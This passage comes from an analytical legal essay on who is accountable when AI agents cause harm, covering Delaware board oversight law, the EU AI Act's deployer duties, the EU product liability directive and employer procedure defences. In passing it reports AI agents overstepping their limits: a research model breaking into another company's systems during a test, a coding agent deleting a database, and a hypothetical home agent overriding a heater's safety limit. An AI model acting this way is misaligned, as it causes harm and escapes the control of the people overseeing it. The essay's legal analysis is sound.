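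Shareholders could probably still bring a case like *Marchand*, since it rests on what the formal record leaves out. They will find it harder to show that directors understood a warning and chose to ignore it, because people are more likely to reveal that in an email than in minutes that a company lawyer has edited. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) observe in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that shareholders continue to support oversight claims with company records, and that pleading bad faith remains difficult.

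### A board whose company runs agents

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by mid-May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Existing cases still allow some fairly confident guesses about how courts would rule.

At the refund marketplace, a system in the sense of *Marchand* would operate at board level. A board committee might discuss AI agents each quarter, and a written rule might require management to report how much the agent paid out without human approval, how often checks found mistakes, and every serious incident. A dashboard that only the operations team looks at would help the directors no more than Blue Bell's laboratory results did.

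A warning would have to reach the directors and be specific. If management told them that in a test the agent had paid a third of the claims supported by fake photographs, and they did nothing, that might be conscious disregard if the payments also broke the law. If management also presented a plan to improve the agent, the Boeing decision suggests that the directors could accept the plan and avoid liability, even if the figure was no better a year later. If nobody had run the test, the directors would not have received this warning, so they could not have consciously disregarded it.

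Even so, the directors would almost certainly owe nothing for the $342,000. Fraud by outsiders is a business risk, and the judge in the SolarWinds case wrote that the board decides how much to spend on preventing it, unless a law requires otherwise. The directors' position would be different if the agent did something that the law requires the company to do properly. Meson's examples of mission-critical systems include a bank's monitoring for money laundering. An agent doing that job would be in the same position as AmSouth's employees, and the bank's board would need a system for overseeing it.

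For an AI developer, keeping models contained during tests is plausibly mission critical, and breaking into another company's computers is more than a bad business decision. A shareholder in a company like OpenAI might argue that warnings to executives never reached the directors because the company had no procedure for passing them on. If the directors had a safety committee, pointing to it would be a strong defense under existing case law, unless the committee had received the warnings and deliberately ignored them.

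### Matera's argument

Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, gives the fullest account of how AI fits this law in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). He argues that AI doesn't change the legal standard, but it does change how directors prove good faith. Companies increasingly use AI to decide which problems people hear about. If a monitoring model misses a fraud, the board gets no warning from it and so can't have ignored one.

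Matera therefore looks for signs that the monitor itself is failing. Its accuracy may decline, or its alerts may become rare while complaints and regulators' inquiries increase. Directors who learn of such signs and keep relying on the monitor may be acting in bad faith. In *Algorithmic Oversight*, Matera recommends that a named manager be responsible for each system, that the board receive regular reports on the system's performance and limits, and that staff have a credible way to escalate problems.

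The idea of a warning about the monitor is useful because it gives directors some reason to care whether a control works. Its legal support is weaker than Matera suggests. He cites *Stone* as a case decided on a failure to respond to repeated violations, but the AmSouth shareholders in that case conceded there were no warnings, and they lost. He also wrote five months before the second Boeing decision. A report that a fraud monitor was getting worse, with a repair plan attached, would closely resemble the stamping reports that Zurn found insufficient.

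Meson accepts Matera's view of the standard but argues that directors can be exposed to liability before anyone uses the AI tool. He calls the decision to deploy AI "a Caremark event". This is sensible advice for a bank automating its legal duties, but it overstates the law for most uses of AI. A court would see an ordinary software purchase as a business decision, and Meson himself says that the duty is greater for more critical systems.

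### Does the law reward paperwork?

The argument for the split is that directors should not be personally liable for the results of everything a large company does. They meet a few times a year and can't supervise thousands of employees or agents. A director who risked personal ruin over one employee's mistake might avoid useful risks or refuse to serve. The company is still accountable when its directors are excused. AmSouth paid its $50 million, and in 2021 Boeing agreed to a criminal penalty of $243.6 million and more than $2 billion in compensation payments.

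Critics can respond that a board needs only the outward signs of oversight. A committee that has a charter and meets often protects directors well from liability, and the AmSouth and Boeing boards both had committees that met regularly while the companies' controls failed.

The charge is only partly fair. Blue Bell had extensive paperwork below board level, and the court in *Marchand* gave the directors no credit for it at that stage. A formal response also does not always protect directors who know of illegality. In *Brewer v. Turner* (2025), a former lawyer at a large bank had written to the board alleging that the bank's overdraft fees broke federal rules. The National Law Review reports that the directors took some action, but the court still allowed the claim to proceed. According to a later order published by the Delaware Courts, one reason was a federal regulator's finding that the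 bank could have stopped the practice in 2019 and intentionally delayed.

The law gives directors little reason to find out whether controls work. A board that orders a tough test of its agents may learn something that it must then act on, while a board that accepts a reassuring summary learns nothing that a shareholder could use against it. Zurn's lenient treatment of boards that receive bad news reduces this problem by making it less risky to ask, but it also makes it less risky to hear the news and do too little.

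The company's own liability is supposed to supply the missing pressure on directors. It is uncertain how much of that pressure reaches them, since shareholders bear the fine and the directors responsible may have left before it is imposed. Insurance also weakens the threat of personal liability. Insurers have funded settlements of oversight claims at many companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026). If a company owes its victims nothing under other laws, there is no such pressure.

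### Who answers to whom

Directors of a Delaware company are accountable to it for making a good-faith effort to set up and monitor a system of oversight. Officers are accountable in the same way for the areas they run. The company is accountable to regulators and victims for the outcome, as far as other laws require. Under this duty, no individual is accountable for a control that everyone honestly believed was working but nobody had properly tested. This could leave no individual accountable under the duty for a large share of the harm AI agents cause, because their failures may go unnoticed until someone looks for them.

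## What the EU AI Act requires of organisations that use AI

The EU's AI Act lists duties in advance for organisations that use AI systems, and regulators can fine them for a breach that harmed nobody. Delaware law instead requires directors to make an honest effort to oversee their company, and judges decide afterwards whether they did. Most of the AI Act's duties for organisations that use AI apply only to "high-risk" systems, and those duties do not apply yet.

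The delay comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It moved the start date of the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late.

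### Which agents are high-risk

The Act has no separate category for AI agents. In its published answers to common questions, the European Commission considers them covered by the ordinary definition of an AI system, but calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use, regardless of how autonomously it acts.

An AI system can qualify as high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment before sale. It can also have one of the specific uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight sensitive areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and credit.

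The refund marketplace's agent is probably not high-risk, because settling refund claims against small businesses is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Ordinary software work, such as the job PocketOS gave its coding agent, is probably not high-risk for the same reason. The Act also excludes most research and testing done before a system reaches the market, so it probably would not have covered OpenAI's unreleased research model. GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case because it was already on sale, and developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate risk-management duties.

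A listed use counts only if it is part of the system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the developer describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company that markets an agent as suitable for almost any task and shows it assessing borrowers cannot exclude that use with a line in its terms of service. Enzai, a company that blogs about AI regulation, quotes a passage that treats several agents as one system when their "linked actions" serve a single high-risk purpose, so a bank could not avoid the rules by having one agent collect payslips and another score them.

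The guidelines are not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) expects the Commission to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

A system on the list does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The developer decides whether the exemption applies and must document that assessment before selling the system, but a regulator can later overrule it.

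### The deployer's duties

The main duties are in *Article 26*, which is available on the European Commission's website. Some require only that a control exists, some that it also operates, and some that it achieves its purpose.

A deployer must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that it uses the system according to the developer's instructions. These measures must operate in practice, so a written policy that staff ignore would not be enough. But the deployer does not have to assess whether the instructions are adequate.

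The deployer must assign oversight of the system to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". This duty requires a control, and a fairly demanding one. An overseer who isn't allowed to stop the system lacks authority, and a deployer would risk a breach if it left that permission as unclear as OpenAI did in June 2026. The article does not specify how many errors an overseer should catch or how long to spend on each decision.

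If the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Of all the duties, this comes closest to requiring a control to work, because unsuitable data is a breach even if somebody checked it. But the duty covers only the data, so a deployer can meet it even when the system makes a bad decision.

**Monitoring, suspending and reporting.** The deployer must monitor the system in practice, following the instructions. If it has reason to think that even correct use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the developer and the regulator without undue delay. It must also immediately report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

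"Reason to consider" looks like an objective test, so a deployer, unlike a Delaware director, could probably breach the duty to suspend by failing to draw an obvious conclusion from what it had seen. The duty still depends on someone having seen relevant evidence.

**Keeping logs.** Deployers must keep whichever of the system's automatic logs they control for at least six months. This duty does not require anybody to read them. Anthropic's logs recorded some of its incidents long before anybody read them. The duty to monitor might require a deployer to read some of its logs, depending on the developer's instructions.

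Deployers must also tell workers before using a high-risk system in their workplace, and tell people when a system on the list makes or helps make decisions about them.

### The impact assessment

Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. According to the law firm Freshfields, this duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance.

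*Article 27* sets out what the fundamental rights impact assessment must contain. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what could harm them, and how people will oversee the system. It must also describe what it will do if things go wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The deployer sends the results to the regulator on a standard form and updates the assessment when circumstances change. Since the Omnibus, it can refer to its data-protection assessment instead of repeating material from it.

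This duty requires an organisation to produce a document. Writing it may lead a bank to notice a risk it had missed. But the bank only has to describe its oversight, and it can do that accurately without knowing whether the oversight catches anything.

### The developer's part, and how a deployer takes it over

Under Article 14, the developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, spot odd behaviour, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. An auditor would call this a design requirement, although the word "effectively" suggests that the oversight should also work.

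Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine what they call an asymmetric division of responsibility for automation bias between developers and deployers. The deployer decides how many cases an overseer handles and what happens to her if she falls behind, and these probably affect her attention more than a warning the developer puts on every screen.

Under *Article 25*, a deployer can also legally become the provider, with all of the developer's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a bank would become a provider if it used an agent sold for general office work to assess borrowers. It would then have to manage the system's risks, test it and show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

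The original developer stops being the provider of that system. It must still hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give the bank enough technical access to test it. These duties do not apply if the developer had clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. The exception is fair to a developer whose customer ignores a clear restriction, but it could leave the bank with every duty and much less knowledge of the system than the company that built it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on this article.

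### Fines and who imposes them

A deployer that breaches Article 26 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. A missing impact assessment is not among the breaches that carry this fine, so each member state has to set its own penalty for it.

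National regulators called market surveillance authorities enforce most of the high-risk rules. For a bank's credit system, the regulator is normally the authority that already supervises the bank. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose developer also built the underlying model, with some exceptions. It supervises the deployers of those systems only if they belong to the developer's corporate group. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Office also gained power to fine the operators it supervises for breaches not on the list.

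A regulator can fine a deployer only if it has breached the Act, however bad the outcome. In setting the size of the fine, the regulator considers how many people the breach affected, how much damage they suffered, the deployer's safety measures, any negligence and what the deployer did to limit the harm.

### A bank's credit agent

Suppose that in 2028 a bank buys an agent to assess personal loan applications. The agent reads applicants' bank records, requests missing documents and recommends approval or refusal. Credit scoring is on the list and the agent profiles people, so it is high-risk and the exemption does not apply. The instructions require a person to confirm every recommendation. The bank's overseer is well trained and free to overrule the agent, but she confirms 400 recommendations a day, which leaves 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift without breaks.

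The agent handles irregular incomes badly. Every day it recommends refusing ten self-employed people whom a careful loan officer would have accepted, and the overseer confirms all ten. After 60 working days the bank has wrongly refused 600 people, some of whom have borrowed elsewhere at higher rates.

| Duty | The bank's position after 60 days |
|---|---|
| Follow the instructions | Met, if they set no minimum time for each decision |
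| Assign competent overseers | Met for competence, training and authority, but open to dispute for support |
| Check input data | Met, because the records were suitable and the agent misread them |
| Monitor | Met, if the bank followed the governance rules in financial-services law |
| Suspend and report | Probably not triggered, because nobody had noticed a pattern |
| Keep logs | Met |
| Assess the impact | Met, because the bank described the overseer's job and sent in the form |

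The entry on monitoring reflects a special rule under which the AI Act treats a bank's monitoring duty as fulfilled if the bank complies with the internal governance rules of financial-services law. This avoids two sets of rules for the same job. But a bank's governance is likely to focus on risks to the bank, which loses far less money by refusing a good customer than by making a bad loan.

A regulator's best argument would be that allowing overseers 72 seconds per decision does not give them the "necessary support". The bank would reply that Article 26 sets no maximum caseload. If the developer's instructions had limited overseers to 60 decisions a day, the bank would clearly be in breach. Whether the bank is in breach therefore depends largely on the developer's instructions, and a developer competing for banks' business has little reason to set a strict limit.

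Whether the bank has to report the refusals could depend on who was refused. If the agent had misread gaps in pay during maternity leave, the refusals might have broken EU equality law. If they had, they would count as a serious incident, which the bank would have to report once it had identified it. EU equality law does not usually protect people from being refused because they are self-employed.

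The bank could have found the problem by slipping recommendations it knew to be wrong into the overseer's queue and counting how many she caught. This test would resemble an auditor performing a control again, but Article 26 does not expressly require it.

### Harm without a breach

A bank that deleted its logs after a month could be fined even if all its lending decisions were right. The 600 applicants have no right to compensation under the Act. They can complain to the regulator or sue under national law, but to win in court they would usually have to prove that the bank was at fault and that its fault caused their loss. The EU's new product liability rules give some victims of defective software a separate claim.

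In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, but it later withdrew the proposal. The directive would have reduced what victims had to prove and let courts demand evidence from AI companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. It would also have created a presumption of causation under certain conditions.

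If the bank had ignored the instructions and let the agent refuse people without a human check, an applicant would still have had to prove that breach and that the refusal cost him money. But the court could have presumed that the breach caused the refusal, unless the bank disproved it. This would have spared the applicant from proving that a human check would have changed the agent's decision, which is very hard for somebody outside the bank.

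The directive would have linked the AI Act's duties to compensation by counting a breach of those duties in the victim's favour. It would have helped the 600 applicants in the original example much less, because its presumption of causation applied only once a claimant had shown fault, and their bank had arguably not breached any duty.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it expected to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. It published the formal notice on 6 October (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the February announcement followed criticism of EU regulation by the US vice president, JD Vance, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

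Without the AI Liability Directive, victims depend on national liability laws that already differ. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the EU, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). She had a point, because each country writes its own law to carry out a directive, but withdrawing it did not remove the existing fragmentation.

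### Are duties that can be checked in advance worth having?

The best reason for these duties is that many victims will never sue. A refused loan applicant doesn't know that a careful loan officer would have accepted him, and his loss may be too small to justify a lawyer. If the bank were liable only for proven harm, it would have little to fear from 600 small mistakes. A regulator can inspect the bank before anyone complains, and the logs preserve evidence that a victim could not collect. Deployers also benefit from knowing beforehand what the law requires, particularly small ones that can't afford to guess wrong about what a court will later call reasonable.

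Critics object that these duties produce oversight in name only. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily deal with the Act's requirement for effective human oversight. An inspector can quickly check a training certificate and a job description, but neither shows whether the overseer thinks about the decisions she reviews. The bank then has a reason to spend money on what the inspector will check. A specialist quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, complained that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". The overseer may also take the blame for decisions she had no time to review.

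This objection is convincing for the duty to assign overseers and the impact assessment, because a deployer can largely satisfy both on paper. It is weaker for the duties on input data and suspension, which depend on facts about the system as well as the deployer's arrangements.

Regulators can also be criticised for what they choose to check. Developers must already test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds that they set beforehand. Regulators could encourage deployers to test their overseers in a similar way, by planting errors and recording how many the overseers catch. The results would be as easy to inspect as a training certificate and would reveal much more about the overseers' performance. The Commission has promised further guidelines on deployers' obligations. These could recommend such tests but could not make them compulsory.

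### Who will answer under the Act

Once the rules apply, deployers of high-risk systems will be accountable to regulators for using the required controls, and developers for designing systems that people can oversee. The Act will not make either accountable to victims for the outcome, though other laws may make them pay. Unless regulators interpret "necessary support" strictly, nobody will have to show that overseers can catch the errors they are meant to catch. Nobody will be accountable under Article 26 for these controls when an agent is not high-risk, such as the one at the refund marketplace.

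## The EU's new product liability rules

The AI Act gives victims no right to compensation, but a separate EU law has made manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products since 1985. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces that law and covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. Liability is strict, so a manufacturer can be liable even if it took care, but a victim must still prove that the product was defective and caused the damage.

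### Which software, and whose

Software counts as a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and a business can be liable even if it gives the software away. Information does not count, so nobody can claim under these rules over the contents of an e-book. A chatbot's maker might therefore argue that bad medical advice is only information. That argument would be much harder to make about an agent that orders the wrong medicine, because placing an order is an action.

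The rules exempt free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. If a company builds such software into an agent it sells, the company is liable for defects in that code, not the volunteers who wrote it.

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else make it, or sells it under their own name. The EU directive's recitals, which introduce the articles and help courts interpret them, explicitly include AI developers. An agent may have two manufacturers if one company trains the model and another builds the agent around it. The model is then probably a component, and if it made the agent defective, the victim can claim full compensation from either company. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. Distributors and some online platforms are liable only if they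 fail to name a responsible company within a month of being asked.

Deployers are not on this list. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a guide for small Austrian businesses, gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts client letters with ChatGPT. In Januschewsky's interpretation, using the software doesn't make her a manufacturer, but she remains liable for mistakes in her letters under the existing rules.

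A deployer can still become a manufacturer if it substantially modifies an agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into use, or if it develops an agent for its own use. A marketplace that built its own refund agent could therefore be a defendant, while one that bought the same agent usually could not.

### The safety people are entitled to expect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. Courts ask what safety the public at large is entitled to expect, regardless of what the victim expected or the manufacturer intended.

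Suppose two companies release home agents with the same fault, but one tested its agent for a year and the other for a weekend. In a negligence case, the first company might win and the second would probably lose. Under the directive, the two agents are equally defective, and both companies must pay.

In judging safety, a court considers how people will foreseeably use the product, including carelessly, and which other products they will connect to it. It also considers whether the product can keep learning after sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The unpredictability that Herbosch sees in agents is therefore a poor excuse for the manufacturer, which chose to sell an unpredictable product.

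A court judges a kettle by what people could expect of it when the manufacturer put it on the market. A software manufacturer keeps control of its product for as long as it can supply updates, so the court considers what people could expect when that control ended. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers may keep control for as long as it provides the service.

Warnings do not remove a defect, so a notice that the agent can make mistakes would not be enough. But releasing a safer version does not by itself make the older one defective.

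When a product is meant to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm is, a court deciding whether it is defective takes into account its failure to do so. This rule would presumably cover an AI monitor sold to stop agents from causing harm. If the monitor missed every harmful action, its manufacturer would gain little by proving that it had been running.

Nobody is entitled to expect an agent that never errs, so a court has to decide which mistakes, and how many, are unacceptable. If even the best home agents occasionally misread a command, a judge might conclude that the public can't yet expect better. That conclusion would depend on how safe agents are, and the defendant's own effort would still be irrelevant.

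### Getting at the evidence

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. When an AI agent caused the damage, this could be nearly impossible without help, because the manufacturer usually holds the logs and test results.

The claimant must first give the court enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court must then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees a document, and can require the manufacturer to present technical material in an understandable form. The manufacturer may have to compile new documents from the evidence it holds. It can also ask for evidence from the claimant. These rules keep part of the withdrawn AI Liability Directive for product claims.

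The court must also presume some facts in the claimant's favour, unless the manufacturer disproves them.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
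| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The first presumption makes it risky to withhold evidence, but a manufacturer cannot disclose records it never made. The recitals partly address this problem by applying the second presumption to products that lack legally required logging. The AI Act will require logging for high-risk systems, but a home agent is probably not high-risk, so its manufacturer might keep few records and still avoid this presumption.

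The second presumption connects controls to outcomes by helping the victim win if the product lacks a safety feature that the law requires. The manufacturer can still be liable for an unsafe product that has every required feature. The presumption also depends on whether the product itself complies with the law. If a bank gave its overseer too little time, it would breach its duty as a deployer, but that probably would not make the agent defective.

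The last presumption could matter most for AI. The recitals mention machine learning as a kind of complexity that may make proof excessively difficult. The claimant does not have to explain how the system works, but she must show that a defect or causal link is likely, so a bad result alone may not be enough.

To rebut a presumption, the manufacturer must show that the agent was safe or that something else caused the damage. The manufacturer's test results can help because they are evidence about the agent. A certificate stating that staff followed the testing procedure would help much less.

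### The defences that remain

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. The manufacturer cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a connected service within its control, or if it failed to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. The directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, but a manufacturer that could have fixed a dangerous flaw and didn't may have to pay for the damage.

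This gives developers a good reason to keep repairing agents after sale. It could also tempt some to give up control, because a developer that sold an agent with no means of updating it could again use the defence for faults that arose later, even though the agent might become more dangerous with age.

Under the other important defence, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible. The manufacturer's own knowledge doesn't matter. Careful testing therefore doesn't protect a company that missed a fault a specialist elsewhere could have found, and a company that tested nothing can still escape liability if the fault was undiscoverable.

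Diligence may still matter as evidence. A company that ran thousands of tests without seeing a fault will have more evidence that nobody could have found it than a company that ran none.

Much will depend on how specifically courts describe the defect. A developer might say that nobody could have predicted that its agent would delete a particular file on a particular night. The victim could reply that the defect was the agent's tendency to exceed its instructions, which researchers already knew how to test for. The victim's description seems closer to the directive's text, because a defect is a lack of safety in the product, not a single event.

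The directive is also unclear about which point in time matters. It refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or" while the manufacturer controlled it, so a developer still running its agent might try to rely on what people knew at launch. One recital mentions only the period of control, which favours the victim.

Countries can also exclude this defence, either by keeping existing rules that do so or by excluding it for particular kinds of product on public-interest grounds. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products. The same claim over an undiscoverable fault could therefore succeed in Finland but fail in Germany.

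A model developer can avoid liability if the agent's defect came from the agent builder's design or instructions. If a hacker or fraudster exploited the defect, that does not reduce what either company owes the victim, but a court can reduce the award if the victim was also at fault. No contract can limit the victim's rights under the directive.

### A scalded customer

Suppose in 2027 a woman in Germany subscribes to a home agent that controls her water heater, and asks it to reduce her electricity bill. The agent heats the tank at night, when power is cheap. To store more heat, it overrides the heater's 60-degree limit and raises the water to 80 degrees. The next morning she scalds her arm. The burn costs her €4,000 in lost wages and medical bills.

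Her hospital record and the heater's temperature history should make the claim plausible. The court orders the developer to disclose the agent's log for that night, which shows that the agent raised the limit itself. Raising the limit is probably an obvious malfunction, so the court presumes a defect. Overheated water typically scalds people, so the court also presumes that the defect caused her injury.

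The developer replies that it tested the agent in 5,000 simulated homes. That shows care, but the agent still overrode a safety limit. The developer also says the behaviour began with last month's update, which is no defence because the developer supplied the update. It could try to prove that nobody could have discovered the fault, but would probably fail if a simple test with cheap night-time power would have revealed the fault. She should recover the €4,000, plus compensation for pain as far as national law allows.

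If her landlord had bought the agent and run it for the whole building, she would still have this claim against the developer. The directive would give her no claim against the landlord, so to sue him she would have to rely on her lease or national negligence law.

### A deleted database

Suppose a company with 20 employees uses a coding agent that deletes its customer database, much as happened at PocketOS. The company spends €50,000 restoring the data and loses €200,000 in sales. It can recover nothing under the directive, even if the agent was plainly defective.

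Only natural persons (people, not companies) can claim compensation. A freelancer qualifies but can't claim for lost work data, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. To avoid too many lawsuits, the recitals extend this exclusion to data that also has some private use. Physical property with mixed use is still covered, such as a laptop used for both work and family. Lost sales alone don't qualify, because they are pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury or damage to property.

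If the same agent had deleted a customer's family photographs from her own computer, she could claim the cost of recovering them, unless she could restore them from a backup for free. The company has to rely on its contract with the supplier or on national law. That contract may cap what the supplier owes, and the directive bans such caps only for claims made under it.

The refund marketplace's sellers would also get nothing, because they lost money but suffered no injury or property damage. The same is true of the bank's 600 refused applicants. Hugging Face could not claim because it is a company. These exclusions matter a great deal for agents because, when their ordinary work goes wrong, the loss is often financial or falls on a business.

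### National laws in December 2026

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had done so by late summer, according to Reed Smith's count. Twelve more had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

Germany has since enacted its law, with the parliamentary vote on 8 October and official publication on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Nicolas confirms in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) that it applies from 9 December. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a new act on 19 November, but the proposed start date is 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Austria's consultation on its draft ended on 12 November, and by 4 December the government had not sent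 a bill to parliament.

The delays matter because a directive normally binds private companies only through national law. In a country that is late to pass that law, a victim may have to sue under the old rules, although judges must interpret the old rules in line with the directive as far as they can.

The 1985 directive also continues to govern products already on the market, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software. An agent on sale since 2025 could come under the new rules after a substantial modification, which can happen through an update or the agent's own learning. Replacing the agent's model might count as a substantial modification if the change went beyond the original risk assessment and made the agent more dangerous.

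### Objections and replies

The law firm Covington (2025) expects the new rules to lead to more claims. *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, an update from the law firm Faegre Drinker, lists the "claimant-friendly" presumptions among the directive's sweeping changes. Businesses can object that a manufacturer unable to prove that a complicated system was safe could have to pay for a defect that was only likely.

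The answer in the recitals is that manufacturers know far more about their products than victims do and can contest every presumption. This is fair when the manufacturer has good records, but less so for a small developer that built its agent on another company's model and can't inspect how that model works.

Businesses may also face different rules in different countries. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the last presumption easier to obtain there. The directive generally forbids countries from adopting stricter or more lenient rules, so courts may have to decide whether this wording is allowed.

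Some politicians think victims still have too little protection. In a European Parliament debate on 22 October, Socialist and Green members called for a separate AI liability act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

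Under the directive, an AI developer will already be liable much as a charger manufacturer is, if its product burns somebody or destroys their belongings. The larger gap is that the directive covers only some kinds of damage, and treating AI like a charger would not change that. The AI Act, which Kokalari cites in reply, does not fill this gap either, because it provides no compensation. Van Sparrentak also wants the new act to cover testing and development. That would fill another gap, since a manufacturer is not liable under the directive for a product it never put on the market or into service, such as a research model that escapes during a test.

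### Who pays for a defective agent

Under the directive, manufacturers, but not ordinary deployers, are accountable to individuals for the outcome when a defective agent injures them, damages their property or destroys their private data. The directive holds nobody accountable for controls as such, though a missing safety feature can make a victim's case easier to prove. It does not cover lost business data or purely financial losses, so victims must rely on contracts and national law for these.

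## Defences based on having procedures: US harassment law and UK fraud law

A manufacturer sued under the EU's product liability rules gains little by showing that it was careful, but two older bodies of law give careful companies a defence. In the United States, an employer is responsible when its supervisors sexually harass employees, but it can sometimes defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment. In the United Kingdom, a company commits a crime if somebody working for it pays a bribe or commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had suitable procedures to prevent this. Both defences resemble the safe harbours that some American lawmakers have proposed for AI developers, and the harassment defence is old enough to show how such a rule works in practice.

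### When a US employer can use the defence

Beth Ann Faragher, a lifeguard for the city of Boca Raton, Florida, between 1985 and 1990, sued the city over unwanted touching and lewd remarks by two of her supervisors. Kimberly Ellerth, a saleswoman at Burlington Industries, said that a manager had threatened to hold back her career if she refused his advances, though he never carried out the threats. The U.S. Supreme Court decided both cases, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, on the same day in June 1998.

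Under these decisions, an employer is vicariously liable (liable for somebody else's wrong) when a supervisor's harassment creates a hostile working environment. The employer may have a defence, but not if the supervisor took a "tangible" action against the employee, such as firing or demoting her. In that case the employer is strictly liable, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Supreme Court Saddles Employers with Liability* explains. Even an excellent anti-harassment policy does not protect the employer then, because the supervisor could take such an action only with power the employer had given him.

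If the supervisor took no such action, the employer can avoid liability or reduce the damages by showing that two things are more likely than not. The first is that the employer took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly. The second is that the employee unreasonably failed to use the employer's procedures or to avoid the harm in some other way. In the *Ellerth* opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the Court said it wanted to encourage "forethought by employers" and early objections from employees.

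So in principle, a good complaints procedure is not a complete defence. An employee who complains at once about serious harassment should still win, because she did what the employer asked of her.

The Court also considered whether a policy worked. It did not let Boca Raton use the defence because the city never gave its written policy to the lifeguards, and the policy did not assure employees that they could bypass a harassing supervisor.

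The rule on tangible actions has a rough parallel for AI agents. The refund marketplace gave its agent the power to take money from sellers' balances, and the agent caused the loss by using that power. On the Court's reasoning, the marketplace would owe the sellers $342,000 regardless of its controls. But OpenAI's agents had no authority to enter Hugging Face's systems, so OpenAI could still raise a defence based on its procedures.

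### How judges came to accept the presence of a policy

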